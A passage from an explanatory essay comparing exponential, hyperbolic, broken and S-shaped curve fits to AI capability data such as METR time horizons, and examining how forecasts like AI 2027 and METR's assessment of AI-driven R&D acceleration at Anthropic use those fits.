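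Longer tasks, like those METR added in November, reduce these problems at the top of the range, but only for work that a program can grade. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked AI models to design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of them useful. Epoch AI notes that the three of its measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers can train directly on the results, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

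## Comparing exponential, super-exponential, broken and S-shaped fits to AI data

In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to four series of AI capability and scored each curve on how well it predicted the performance of later models. The table lists the curves from slowest to fastest growth. For METR's data, y is the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means a constant doubling time.

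| Curve | Formula | Parameters | What it means for METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + b·t | 2 | One doubling time throughout |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | 4 | One doubling time for reasoning models, another for the rest, and a jump between them |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet | 2 or 4 | The doubling time changes once at most |
| Log-augmented | a + t·(b + c·ln t) | 3 | Doubling times shrink, but ever more slowly |
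| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² | 3 | The growth rate rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | a + b·(t + t₀)^p | 4 | The growth rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(c·t) | 3 | A double exponential |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | 3 | Infinite on a fixed date |

The four series are the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from the coding benchmark WeirdML.

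The test uses an expanding window. For the time horizon, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and predicted the time horizons of models released in the following six months. It then added the next model to the training data, refitted all eight curves and predicted again, repeating this until no models were left. A curve's score is its average out-of-sample error. Epoch AI also scored predictions over other periods, from just the next model to a full year ahead, but it had decided beforehand to use six months as the main test.

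Progress had sped up on three of the series: the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best across the three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about 2 to 3 times as fast as other models. But several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on each series, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

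Six months is too short to distinguish these curves. An exponential time horizon that doubles every 100 days can be compared with a hyperbola of the kind used for world output, with a scale exponent B of 0.125 and the same starting level and growth rate. The hyperbola is 12% higher after six months and 19 times higher after two years. METR says that the error bars on a single time horizon have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so a 12% gap is too small to detect. A longer test would show the difference, but there are few independent periods to test on. Even at six months each, only four non-overlapping periods fit between January 2024 and April 2026.

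Epoch AI tested how much its rankings depended on single observations by dropping one at a time and checking whether a different curve ranked first. It counted any curve that beat the leader in at least 5% of these checks among the best performers. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test. It also prepared the data in four ways, because a burst of new releases can look like faster progress, and its broad conclusions held in all four.

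The reasoning split benefits from hindsight, which the window does not remove. Epoch AI chose the split in 2026, but nobody could have drawn a line for reasoning models in January 2024, because there were none. The piecewise line is a fairer candidate, since the computer has to find the break in the training data and the Bayesian information criterion penalises the extra parameters. "Reasoning" is also a loose label for the cause, because over the same few months developers began using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its scores.

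### Why WeirdML showed no acceleration

A single straight line predicted WeirdML best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on work under those conditions, so progress there may really have stayed steady.

The other explanation is that the test was too weak. For WeirdML, the first training window ran to January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model in METR's series, so none of the forecasts spanned the arrival of reasoning models. For the time horizon, the first window closed eight months before that release, so a single straight line scored worse because it missed the change. On WeirdML, it could score worse only by getting the later slope wrong. The result is therefore only weak evidence that WeirdML progress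 stayed steady.

### Hyperbolas and their singularity dates

METR compared three curves on models released between early 2019 and March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola. A few months later, an analysis posted online reached the opposite conclusion. METR had just measured GPT-5, and the analysis fitted

h = C/(t_c − t)^q

to the updated time horizons. This is the solution of the growth equation, with q equal to 1/B. At q = 1, its squared error was a third of the exponential's.

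The comparison was invalid because the analyst had fitted the hyperbola to the time horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, then measured both errors on the original scale. This put the exponential at a disadvantage, since a fit in logs can leave large absolute errors on the newest models. When another analyst fitted both curves on the original scale, the exponential's error was about half that of the hyperbola with q = 2. The exponential also fitted better when both curves were fitted in logs. The first analyst accepted the correction.

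The singularity dates would have been a warning even without that mistake. The fitted curve reached infinity on 6 November 2025 with q = 1, on 6 May 2026 with q = 2 and on 15 November 2026 with q = 3. Each step in q moved the date by about six months, and there was no reason in the data to stop at 3, because the fit kept improving up to q = 40, where B is 0.025 and the curve is almost an exponential. All three dates have passed, and five days after the last one, Kinniment and colleagues reported a longest time horizon of 27 hours.

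*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also failed to date a singularity from METR's data. It used a Bayesian model, which starts with a prior range of plausible dates and narrows it as far as the data allow. The range hardly changed, so the data contained almost no information about the date.

The same essay fitted four other shapes (linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating) to the ability scores behind METR's time horizons. They fitted equally well, although their forecasts differ by years. The essay scored them by leaving out individual observations, which tests how well a curve fits within the period of the data, not how well it forecasts, so a tie is unsurprising. The power-law fit was evidence against slowing growth, since its exponent was above 1. When the essay added METR's older models, it found a visible kink before mid-2024 that a single smooth trend fitted poorly.

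### Measuring against human success rates

A different definition of the time horizon gives much stronger support for a hyperbola. METR defines the horizon as the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the length at which the model stops being more reliable than the people METR hired, who also fail at long tasks. In METR's data, the human success rate falls to 50% at 98 minutes, and GPT-5's does so at 137 minutes. But human success falls more gradually as tasks get longer, so the two curves cross at about 4.5 hours, which is GPT-5's human-relative time horizon.

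On this measure, the doubling time over the whole record is 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for METR's. To compare an exponential with a hyperbola, the essay used the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2·ln L

The Akaike information criterion has the same form as the Bayesian information criterion, but its penalty is 2 points per parameter regardless of sample size. A small-sample correction increases the penalty slightly. Akaike weights convert the models' scores into shares that add up to 1.

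| Measure | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Human-relative time horizon | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The essay left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of this comparison because METR had to test them differently, and it warns that the weights are very sensitive to which models are included.

A bigger problem is that the definition itself produces infinities. If the log odds of success are α + β·ln t for a task of length t, the two curves cross where

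ln t = (α of the model − α of people)/(β of people − β of the model)

As the model's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator goes to zero and the crossing point goes to infinity, whether or not the model's progress is accelerating. An infinite crossing point means only that the two lines are parallel when extrapolated far beyond the longest task anyone has tried.

The results for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out just after the analysis, illustrate this. The human slope was −0.38 and the slope for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's best model at the time, was −0.58, so the crossing was at 440 minutes. Opus 4.5 had a slope of −0.40, which put its crossing at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. A slope of −0.42 would have doubled the difference from the human slope and cut the crossing to about 15 months. According to the essay, the 444 billion figure should not be taken literally.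 The essay also includes a comparison with a hypothetical stronger group of people who succeed at half of all 16-hour tasks, rather than the 22% that METR's data imply. Against them, Opus 4.5's time horizon is 36 minutes, slightly shorter than the 39 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The fitted date on which models overtake people on tasks of every length is 2 September 2026 with METR's human data and 28 December 2026 with the stronger group. An Akaike weight of 0.99 is therefore good evidence about the shape of this ratio, but little evidence about whether METR's time horizon, or capability in general, is growing hyperbolically.

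### Testing for a rising rate of acceleration

Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, proposed looking for a "jolt", a positive third derivative of capability, which means that the acceleration of capability is itself increasing. Orban's detector found 85% to 95% of the jolts in simulated series, depending on the noise, and raised false alarms in 5% to 15% of series without one. He did not run it on real AI data because he knew of no series long and consistent enough.

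Testing for a positive third derivative, or "jolt", cannot separate super-exponential growth from exponential growth. The third derivative of e^(k·t) is k³·e^(k·t), which is positive at every date when k is positive. Orban acknowledges that a positive jolt does not necessarily mean that doubling times are shrinking. A better test for that is the second derivative of the logarithm, which is zero for an exponential and positive when doubling times are shrinking. It is also easier to estimate than a third derivative, because each further derivative magnifies the noise.

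### The S-curve that put the midpoint in 2025

The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data reaches half its ceiling on 6 June 2025. On METR's original tasks, the best models on either side of that date were o3, with a time horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, with 109 minutes. If the curve passes between those two values on that date, its ceiling is roughly 200 minutes.

Later models have gone well past the ceiling. Seven weeks before the date on the paper, METR published a result of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the same tasks. That result alone is weak evidence, because its 95% range ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Opus 4.6 is harder to reconcile with the ceiling. Cotra's range for it starts at 5.3 hours (318 minutes). METR measured it on the revised tasks, which had raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by 55% as well gives 310 minutes, still just below the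 bottom of the range. The 27-hour figure for November 2026 is about eight times the original ceiling.

The paper's second model multiplies a base term by one plus a reasoning term. It puts the midpoint for base capability in November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026. Its projection follows METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattens. METR's November results show no flattening, with time horizons still doubling every 3.6 months, though these results are based on new tasks.

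The S-curve looked convincing in February because errors were measured in minutes. Its mean squared error was 27 minutes squared, against 340 for METR's exponential, so the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes. An error of 5 minutes is tiny for GPT-5 but far larger than GPT-2's entire time horizon, which was about 2 seconds. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. From o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, the original time horizons rose only from 94 to 173 minutes, a doubling every 247 days. In the S-curve fit, this slow stretch became the start of a plateau.

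Ge and colleagues warn against comparing these errors, and another result in their paper shows why. A version of their two-part model with exponential terms has an error of 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's exponential. But the model becomes exactly METR's curve when its reasoning term is set to zero, so with the best parameters its error would be no higher than METR's. Its error is larger because they chose the parameters to predict individual task results, not to minimize the gap in minutes.

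Their theoretical argument also conflicts with the data. They analyse a plain product of logistic curves to show that several staggered S-curves can look exponential before levelling off. The growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates, and each logistic curve's growth rate falls steadily from the start, so the product's growth rate must also fall. Growth in time horizons, however, has sped up since 2019. Their fitted model allows this because, unlike the product in the theorem, it multiplies the base by one plus the reasoning term, so reasoning can begin to add growth late.

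A later version of the paper, *Position*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Its title replaces the earlier question with the statement that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. The abstract still says that the midpoint has passed.

None of this rules out a plateau at a higher level. The equation of the curve shows why early data cannot locate one:

y = L/(1 + e^(−k·(t − m)))

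L is the ceiling and m is the midpoint. Long before m, y is almost exactly L·e^(k·(t − m)), which is an exponential. If the ceiling is twice as high and the midpoint comes one doubling time later, this expression does not change. At a doubling time of 110 days, a ceiling a thousand times higher puts the midpoint only three years later, and the early data look the same.

A logistic curve departs gradually from the exponential it started on. It is 10% below that exponential when y has reached 10% of its ceiling, and 50% below at the midpoint. A 50% gap is about the size of METR's usual error for one model. Averaging over many models helps, but a researcher still has to wait until the series is near or past the midpoint to detect the bend. METR also notes that when researchers fit only the left side of a logistic curve, small differences in the data lead to "wildly different asymptotes". As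 of July 2025, METR had found no clear case of slower-than-exponential progress in any of the domains it examined.

### Doubling times, one period at a time

A simpler check is to compare doubling times across periods, which requires no curve fitting. Doubling times shrink steadily on a hyperbola but drop once and then stay level after a trend break. The table divides METR's record into five periods, using the revised estimates for every model except GPT-2.

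| Period | Time horizon at start and end | Days | Doublings | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4, Feb 2019 to Mar 2023 | 2 seconds to 3.5 minutes | 1,489 | 6.7 | 222 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o, to May 2024 | 3.5 to 5 minutes | 426 | 0.5 | 828 |
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to Feb 2025 | 5 to 60 minutes | 287 | 3.6 | 80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, to Aug 2025 | 60 to 214 minutes | 164 | 1.8 | 89 |
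| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, to Feb 2026 | 214 to 720 minutes | 182 | 1.8 | 104 |

The doubling time falls sharply once, in the period when reasoning models arrived. If anything it lengthens afterwards, but the differences between the last three rows are well within the noise. An error of a factor of 1.5 at either end of the fourth row would put its doubling time anywhere from 68 to 131 days. The table's figure for GPT-5 also predates a software correction that, according to METR (2026), lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%. If the GPT-5 figure fell by the full 20% and the others stayed the same, the last two doubling times would become 108 and 88 days, reversing their order.

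The growth rate in the third row is probably too high, because that row crosses the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI. The first row and the last two lie almost entirely outside this range. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled every 97 days, 2.3 times as fast as in the first row. The small difference in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes therefore doesn't fully explain the acceleration, whose size agrees with Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning models.

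The boundaries also matter. Merging the second and third rows changes the sequence of doubling times to 222, 174, 89 and 104 days. Anyone who ran this version in August 2025, before Opus 4.6, would have seen three doubling times, each shorter than the last, and might well have fitted a hyperbola.

A hyperbola that matches the first and fourth rows has a B of about 0.12 and reaches infinity in March 2028. The next table compares its forecasts from GPT-5 onwards with those of two exponentials, one that doubles every 196 days, the long-run pace, and one that doubles every 89 days, the pace in the fourth row.

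| Forecast from August 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Best model, 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 196 days | 6.8 hours | 19 hours |
| Exponential, 89 days | 14.6 hours | 136 hours |
| Hyperbola | 19.4 hours | 820 hours |
| METR's estimate | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | Up to 27 hours, on new tasks |

For Opus 4.6, the faster exponential comes closest, but all three forecasts fall inside METR's range. The gaps between the forecasts are much larger for the November figure. If that figure is taken at face value, the slow exponential fits best, while the faster exponential is 5 times too high and the hyperbola is 30 times too high.

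The 27-hour time horizon for 20 November can't be taken at face value, because METR changed the tasks. If the time horizon had doubled every 3.6 months since Opus 4.6, as METR's new results indicate, it would have reached about 74 hours by that date. Most likely, the new tasks give a shorter time horizon for the same ability. Correcting for this would also bring the data closer to the 89-day exponential. But a change of tasks seems unlikely to account for a factor of 30, since the largest change for any model in January's revision was a factor of 2.4.

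There may have been a second break in late 2025. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR used scores on a version of the ECI, including some for models Anthropic had not released. Two breaks in two years would look more like the steady shortening of doubling times that a hyperbola requires.

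But this depends on which models go on the graph. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew it with public models only, with one model family only, and with the largest family available at each date. Anthropic introduced a larger family, Mythos, during this period, and dprkay found that a jump at that point followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matches the data quite well. In its assessment, METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a smaller change in slope. The two slopes are statistically compatible, and a one-time jump from building a larger model would not be expected to repeat every year.

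### Choosing among fits

The mistakes in these studies suggest an order of work for anyone comparing curves on a short series of AI data.

1. Choose the scale, the models and the start date before looking at the fits. Then fit every curve on that same scale. For time horizons this should normally be the logarithm, because the errors are proportional and a fit in minutes uses only the newest models.
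2. Calculate doubling times for successive periods and move the boundaries to see whether the pattern survives. Leave out any stretch where the tasks or the scale changed.
3. Include at least one broken trend and one S-curve among the candidates. Let the computer search for the date of the break and charge for that search, even if the date now seems obvious.
4. Score the curves on later models, at the distance that matters for the forecast. A tie at six months is no reason to trust any of the curves at three years. Add a simple rival, such as the latest doubling time continued unchanged, and count how many of the test periods do not overlap.
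5. Remove one model at a time and refit. Report every curve that sometimes comes first, not only the winner. If a singularity date or a ceiling moves by years when one model goes, or stays wherever the prior put it, do not report it as a finding.
6. Repeat the comparison on a series that shares neither tasks nor scale with the first. A bend that appears only in one measure may come from how that measure is built.

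On METR's data, the second and fourth steps are evidence against any hyperbola steep enough to reach infinity by early 2028, and results from later models rule out a ceiling near 200 minutes. A single break in 2024 is still the simplest description, but a gentle quadratic or power law passes the same tests, because over two years it differs from a broken line by less than the error on one model.

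## Using a fitted AI trend in a forecast

To predict an event's date from METR's trend, a forecaster needs a starting time horizon, a current doubling time, a rule for how the doubling time will change, and the time horizon that the event requires. The first two come from measurements, with all the errors described above. The other two are mostly judgement, and different choices can move the predicted date by years.

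The best-known forecast of this kind is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that does all the coding of the company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extends METR's trend. It starts in March 2025 from 15 minutes, the task length at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 80% of the time, and uses a median doubling time of 4.5 months.

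### Each doubling 10% shorter

In the super-exponential version of the model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4 months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24. The first n doublings together take

40·(1 − 0.9^n) months

and since 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. This is a hyperbola with a scale exponent B of about 0.15, because 2^(−0.15) is 0.9. METR's doubling times since 2019 imply a B of only about 0.06.

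The table starts at 15 minutes in March 2025, and the first doubling takes 4 months. As in the model, a year means 2,000 working hours and a month means 160 hours.

| Time horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.3 | April 2028 | April 2027 | December 2029 |
| 1 year | 13.0 | July 2029 | September 2027 | May 2033 |
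| 10 years | 16.3 | August 2030 | December 2027 | August 2037 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | December 2032 | April 2028 | April 2052 |
| Infinite | – | Never | July 2028 | Never |

The 10% cut brings a one-year time horizon forward by 22 months and a ten-year one by 32 months. It also makes the forecast date depend much less on the time horizon required, so a forecaster can be very unsure of that requirement and still get a fairly precise date. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 10 years on METR's tasks, with an 80% range from 1 month to 1,200 years. The 10% cut shrinks the calendar time covered by that range to one year, from more than four and a half years with a constant doubling time.

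The starting level also makes little difference. Starting from 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes delays the one-year time horizon by two years at a constant doubling time, but by less than five months with the cut. The date of the infinite time horizon does not change. Lifland later responded to this kind of objection by saying that the probability of super-exponential growth should be lower if the starting time horizon is much shorter. That is sensible, but it means the forecaster has to account for the starting level when setting the probability, because the curve barely reflects it.

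### Reasons to assume acceleration

Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons. The first was that time horizons had doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every 7 months since 2019, though they noted that the faster figure rested on few models. The second was that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Someone who can plan and correct mistakes over a month probably needs few new skills for the second month. They were unsure whether this applied to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

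If an AI will someday outperform people at tasks of every length, its time horizon will then be infinite. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) concludes that "the trend must shoot to infinity in finite time".

The conclusion could hold only for a time horizon measured relative to people. On METR's definition, as long as the success rate falls with task length, it drops to 50% at some length, even for a system that outperforms every person at every task. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged this in a footnote and added that it was unclear how much the argument implied about the range they were forecasting. Even on a definition that allows an infinite time horizon, the argument doesn't establish when the trend would bend upwards. Time horizons could double at a steady pace until they reached a century and only then start doubling faster.

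The remaining reason is that AI may speed up AI research. The model treats this separately, so growth accelerates even in the version with a "constant" doubling time. AI's progress multiplier is 1 when it provides no help and rises as the superhuman coder gets closer. Researchers can check the predicted speedup year by year inside AI companies, which they can't do for the infinite time horizon.

### The critique and the corrections

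Lifland gave the super-exponential version a 45% probability and Jurkovic 40%. Neither estimated these probabilities from data, and the original model fixed the cut at 10% without a range.

The main published critique is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025), by the pseudonymous writer titotal. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, much of it criticizes the shape of the super-exponential curve as unjustified. A second complaint was that the model's curves fit past data poorly. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thought titotal demanded too close a fit in several places.

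The next table applies the 10% rule on its own, backwards and forwards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, so that the results can be compared with METR's record.

| | 10% rule | Constant 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 4 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.9 minutes | 1.0 minute | 3.5 minutes |
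| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 15 minutes | 12 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 9.0 hours | 7.2 hours | 12 hours |
| Best public model, 20 November 2026 | 126 hours | 37 hours | Up to 27 hours, on new tasks |

The rule by itself fits the past data reasonably well. It is off by a factor of three for GPT-4o and by a factor of two or less for the other models. A constant doubling time of 4 months fits GPT-2 badly because progress used to be slower. But the rule's forecast for November 2026 is almost five times METR's figure, though the change of tasks could explain part of that gap. The full model adds the effect of AI on research to this rule, so its curves may not fit as well.

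Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025 in response to earlier feedback. The median date from the time-horizon method moved back 18 months, from August 2027 to February 2029. About 13 months came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. Another 5 came from letting the chance of super-exponential growth rise with the time horizon instead of fixing it at the start. Putting a range around the 10% added only about one month.

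In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a correction for a coding error in their second method. Suppose the progress multiplier is 1.1 today and will be 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, their formula should have given 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The error had made the median date about nine months earlier. They also added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuition. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says the replacement model is a significant restructuring and that some of titotal's points were useful in building it.

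The required time horizon remained a matter of opinion. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he required for automating a company's coding from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had come to prefer extrapolating how much AI speeds up software engineers. They doubted that any finite time horizon would correspond to full automation, and said that disagreement over super-exponential growth could lead to "vastly different predictions".

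### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the strongest evidence so far that AI is accelerating its own development. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. They judged that progress had roughly doubled in speed on well-specified tasks.

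Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes models from all developers, the ratio is 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make recent growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

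METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. The public part of the case therefore rests mainly on one index over one year. dprkay's combination of a one-time jump and a smaller rise in slope fits the public models about as well.

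METR's time horizons do not show a matching change. If they had followed the index, the 89-day doubling time that METR reported in January would have fallen to about 47 days. Two weeks after the assessment, METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days). This is a reason not to apply "twice as fast" directly to a time-horizon curve, though it does not refute the assessment, because the figure comes from different tasks and public models.

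A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger effect on researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this effect by dividing capability growth between training compute and better software. If software supplied half of the earlier growth and compute grows no faster than before, software progress must triple for the total to double. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays the same, tripling software progress takes nine times the labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 times, and about 10 times once she accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging, but the equal weights are an assumption, and self-reports of productivity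 may be too high.

### How the AI Futures Project used it

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, combined METR's two judgements into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. (Eighty per cent of the 0.9 by which the index sped up is 0.72, which is added to the original speed of 1.) They calculated that this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect that, if nobody deliberately slows down, 2027 will bring a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

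They used several methods and listed the result of each.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
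| Keep only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The earliest date comes from the most elaborate method and deserves the least trust. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's simulation had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. The method keeps only the few runs that match METR's figure. In most of those runs, AI already had considerably better research judgement in September 2026 than the simpler method assumes. If the simulation was wrong for some other reason, those runs match the speed-up by accident and their forecasts are of little use. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later. They say they could not reach strong conclusions about why the model had failed.

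The five simpler methods give dates in 2027 or 2028 without assuming a self-reinforcing loop, since most of them only extend recent growth. They are not independent evidence, because several use Anthropic's figures over much the same period, and one misleading year at the company would shift all of those dates together.

### Shorter timelines or a loop that sustains itself

Faster progress brings full automation of AI research closer. Whether progress would then keep accelerating is a separate question. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) analyses it as a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

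A small model shows what the loop requires. Suppose that when the level of AI software doubles, research labour rises by a factor of 2^a. Suppose also that, with compute fixed, doubling labour multiplies research effort by 2^b, and that each doubling of software makes the next improvement 2^β times as hard. The growth rate of software then follows the growth equation with

B = a·b − β

so the loop accelerates only if a·b is greater than β. If b is one half and β is 1, labour must more than quadruple each time software doubles. Below that, AI can make research much faster for a while, but progress slows again unless something else keeps growing. Kremer's loop of people and ideas has the same structure.

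Davidson thinks the assessment gives strong evidence for the first stage, since a moderate rise in the ECI brought a large increase in labour. For the second stage, a doubling of progress rules out the view that a shortage of compute makes extra labour almost useless, but not a later shortage or a dependence on algorithms that work only at larger scales. The third stage looks slightly stronger than he had thought. He therefore updates strongly towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards a self-sustaining explosion, and is less confident than the AI Futures Project.

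We cannot estimate B from the past year, because compute kept growing throughout it. Compute may have mattered even more than Davidson allows. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, and that compute for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration. If so, the past year is weaker evidence that labour alone can speed up AI progress. Tadepalli also objects to the next step in the AI Futures Project's forecast, from automating AI research to outperforming experts in nearly every field. That step may require data from outside AI research, which METR did not examine.

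### Evidence from real work, and a gain that may fade

Success on tasks that a program can grade may greatly overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their own internal use of AI. Naam converts ECI scores into time horizons and gets 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best model on 1 September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

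Part of this gap comes from the conversion and from comparing different models. When Naam matches the models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. METR's own figure of 27 hours is for 50% success. If the 80% time horizon is still about a fifth as long, it is a little over 5 hours, or roughly 27 and 36 times the companies' figures. That leaves a gap of about thirtyfold, which is too large for noise to explain.

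A constant gap, like the one METR found for operating a computer, would not change the growth rate. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Those four months are only long enough for about one doubling at the current pace METR measures, so this is weak evidence about growth. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, the company whose acceleration is in dispute, because Anthropic has not published comparable figures.

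The recent pace could also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* attributes it to reinforcement learning, which developers had only begun to use on a large scale. A company can quickly multiply its spending on a new method while that spending is a small part of its budget, but once it becomes a sizable part, it can grow little faster than the budget itself. The essay therefore predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Time horizons had not slowed to their earlier pace by November 2026, and METR's assessment suggests that help from AI may be replacing the original boost, but the predicted slowdown could still come by the end of 2027.

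### Reporting several curves

Several curves predict METR's data about equally well over six months, so a forecast that gives a single date hides the choice of curve. A better report has one row for each curve consistent with the data. The next table starts from a time horizon of 27 hours on 20 November 2026 and uses a 50% success rate throughout.

| Assumption | Time horizon a year later | One-year time horizon | Ten-year time horizon |
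|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling 110 days, each one 10% shorter | 380 hours | May 2028 | October 2028 |
| 110 days throughout | 270 hours | October 2028 | October 2029 |
| 110 days to the end of 2027, then 196 | 270 hours | May 2029 | February 2031 |
| 196 days throughout | 100 hours | March 2030 | January 2032 |

The forecaster should then state how likely each row is, and say which of those probabilities come from data. Suppose someone gives the rows weights of 20%, 40%, 25% and 15%. Ignoring errors within each row, the chance of a one-year time horizon by the end of 2028 is 60%, the sum of the first two weights. Anyone who disagrees can change the weights without rebuilding the model. Averaging the four dates would hide the weights and might produce a date that none of the curves supports.

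The time horizon required for the event needs a separate estimate. If real work requires a time horizon 33 times longer than the benchmark suggests, that adds five doublings. This delays the one-year mark by 18 months in the second row but by only 8 months in the first. A forecast should therefore show the required time horizon alongside the curve, so that a steep curve doesn't hide uncertainty about the requirement.

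The forecast should also include the date when new data could change the weights. After a year, the first two rows differ by a factor of 1.4, which is less than METR's usual error on one model. The difference reaches a factor of four in July 2028, when error ranges of a factor of two either way stop overlapping. By then, AI on the accelerating curve would already have passed a one-year time horizon.
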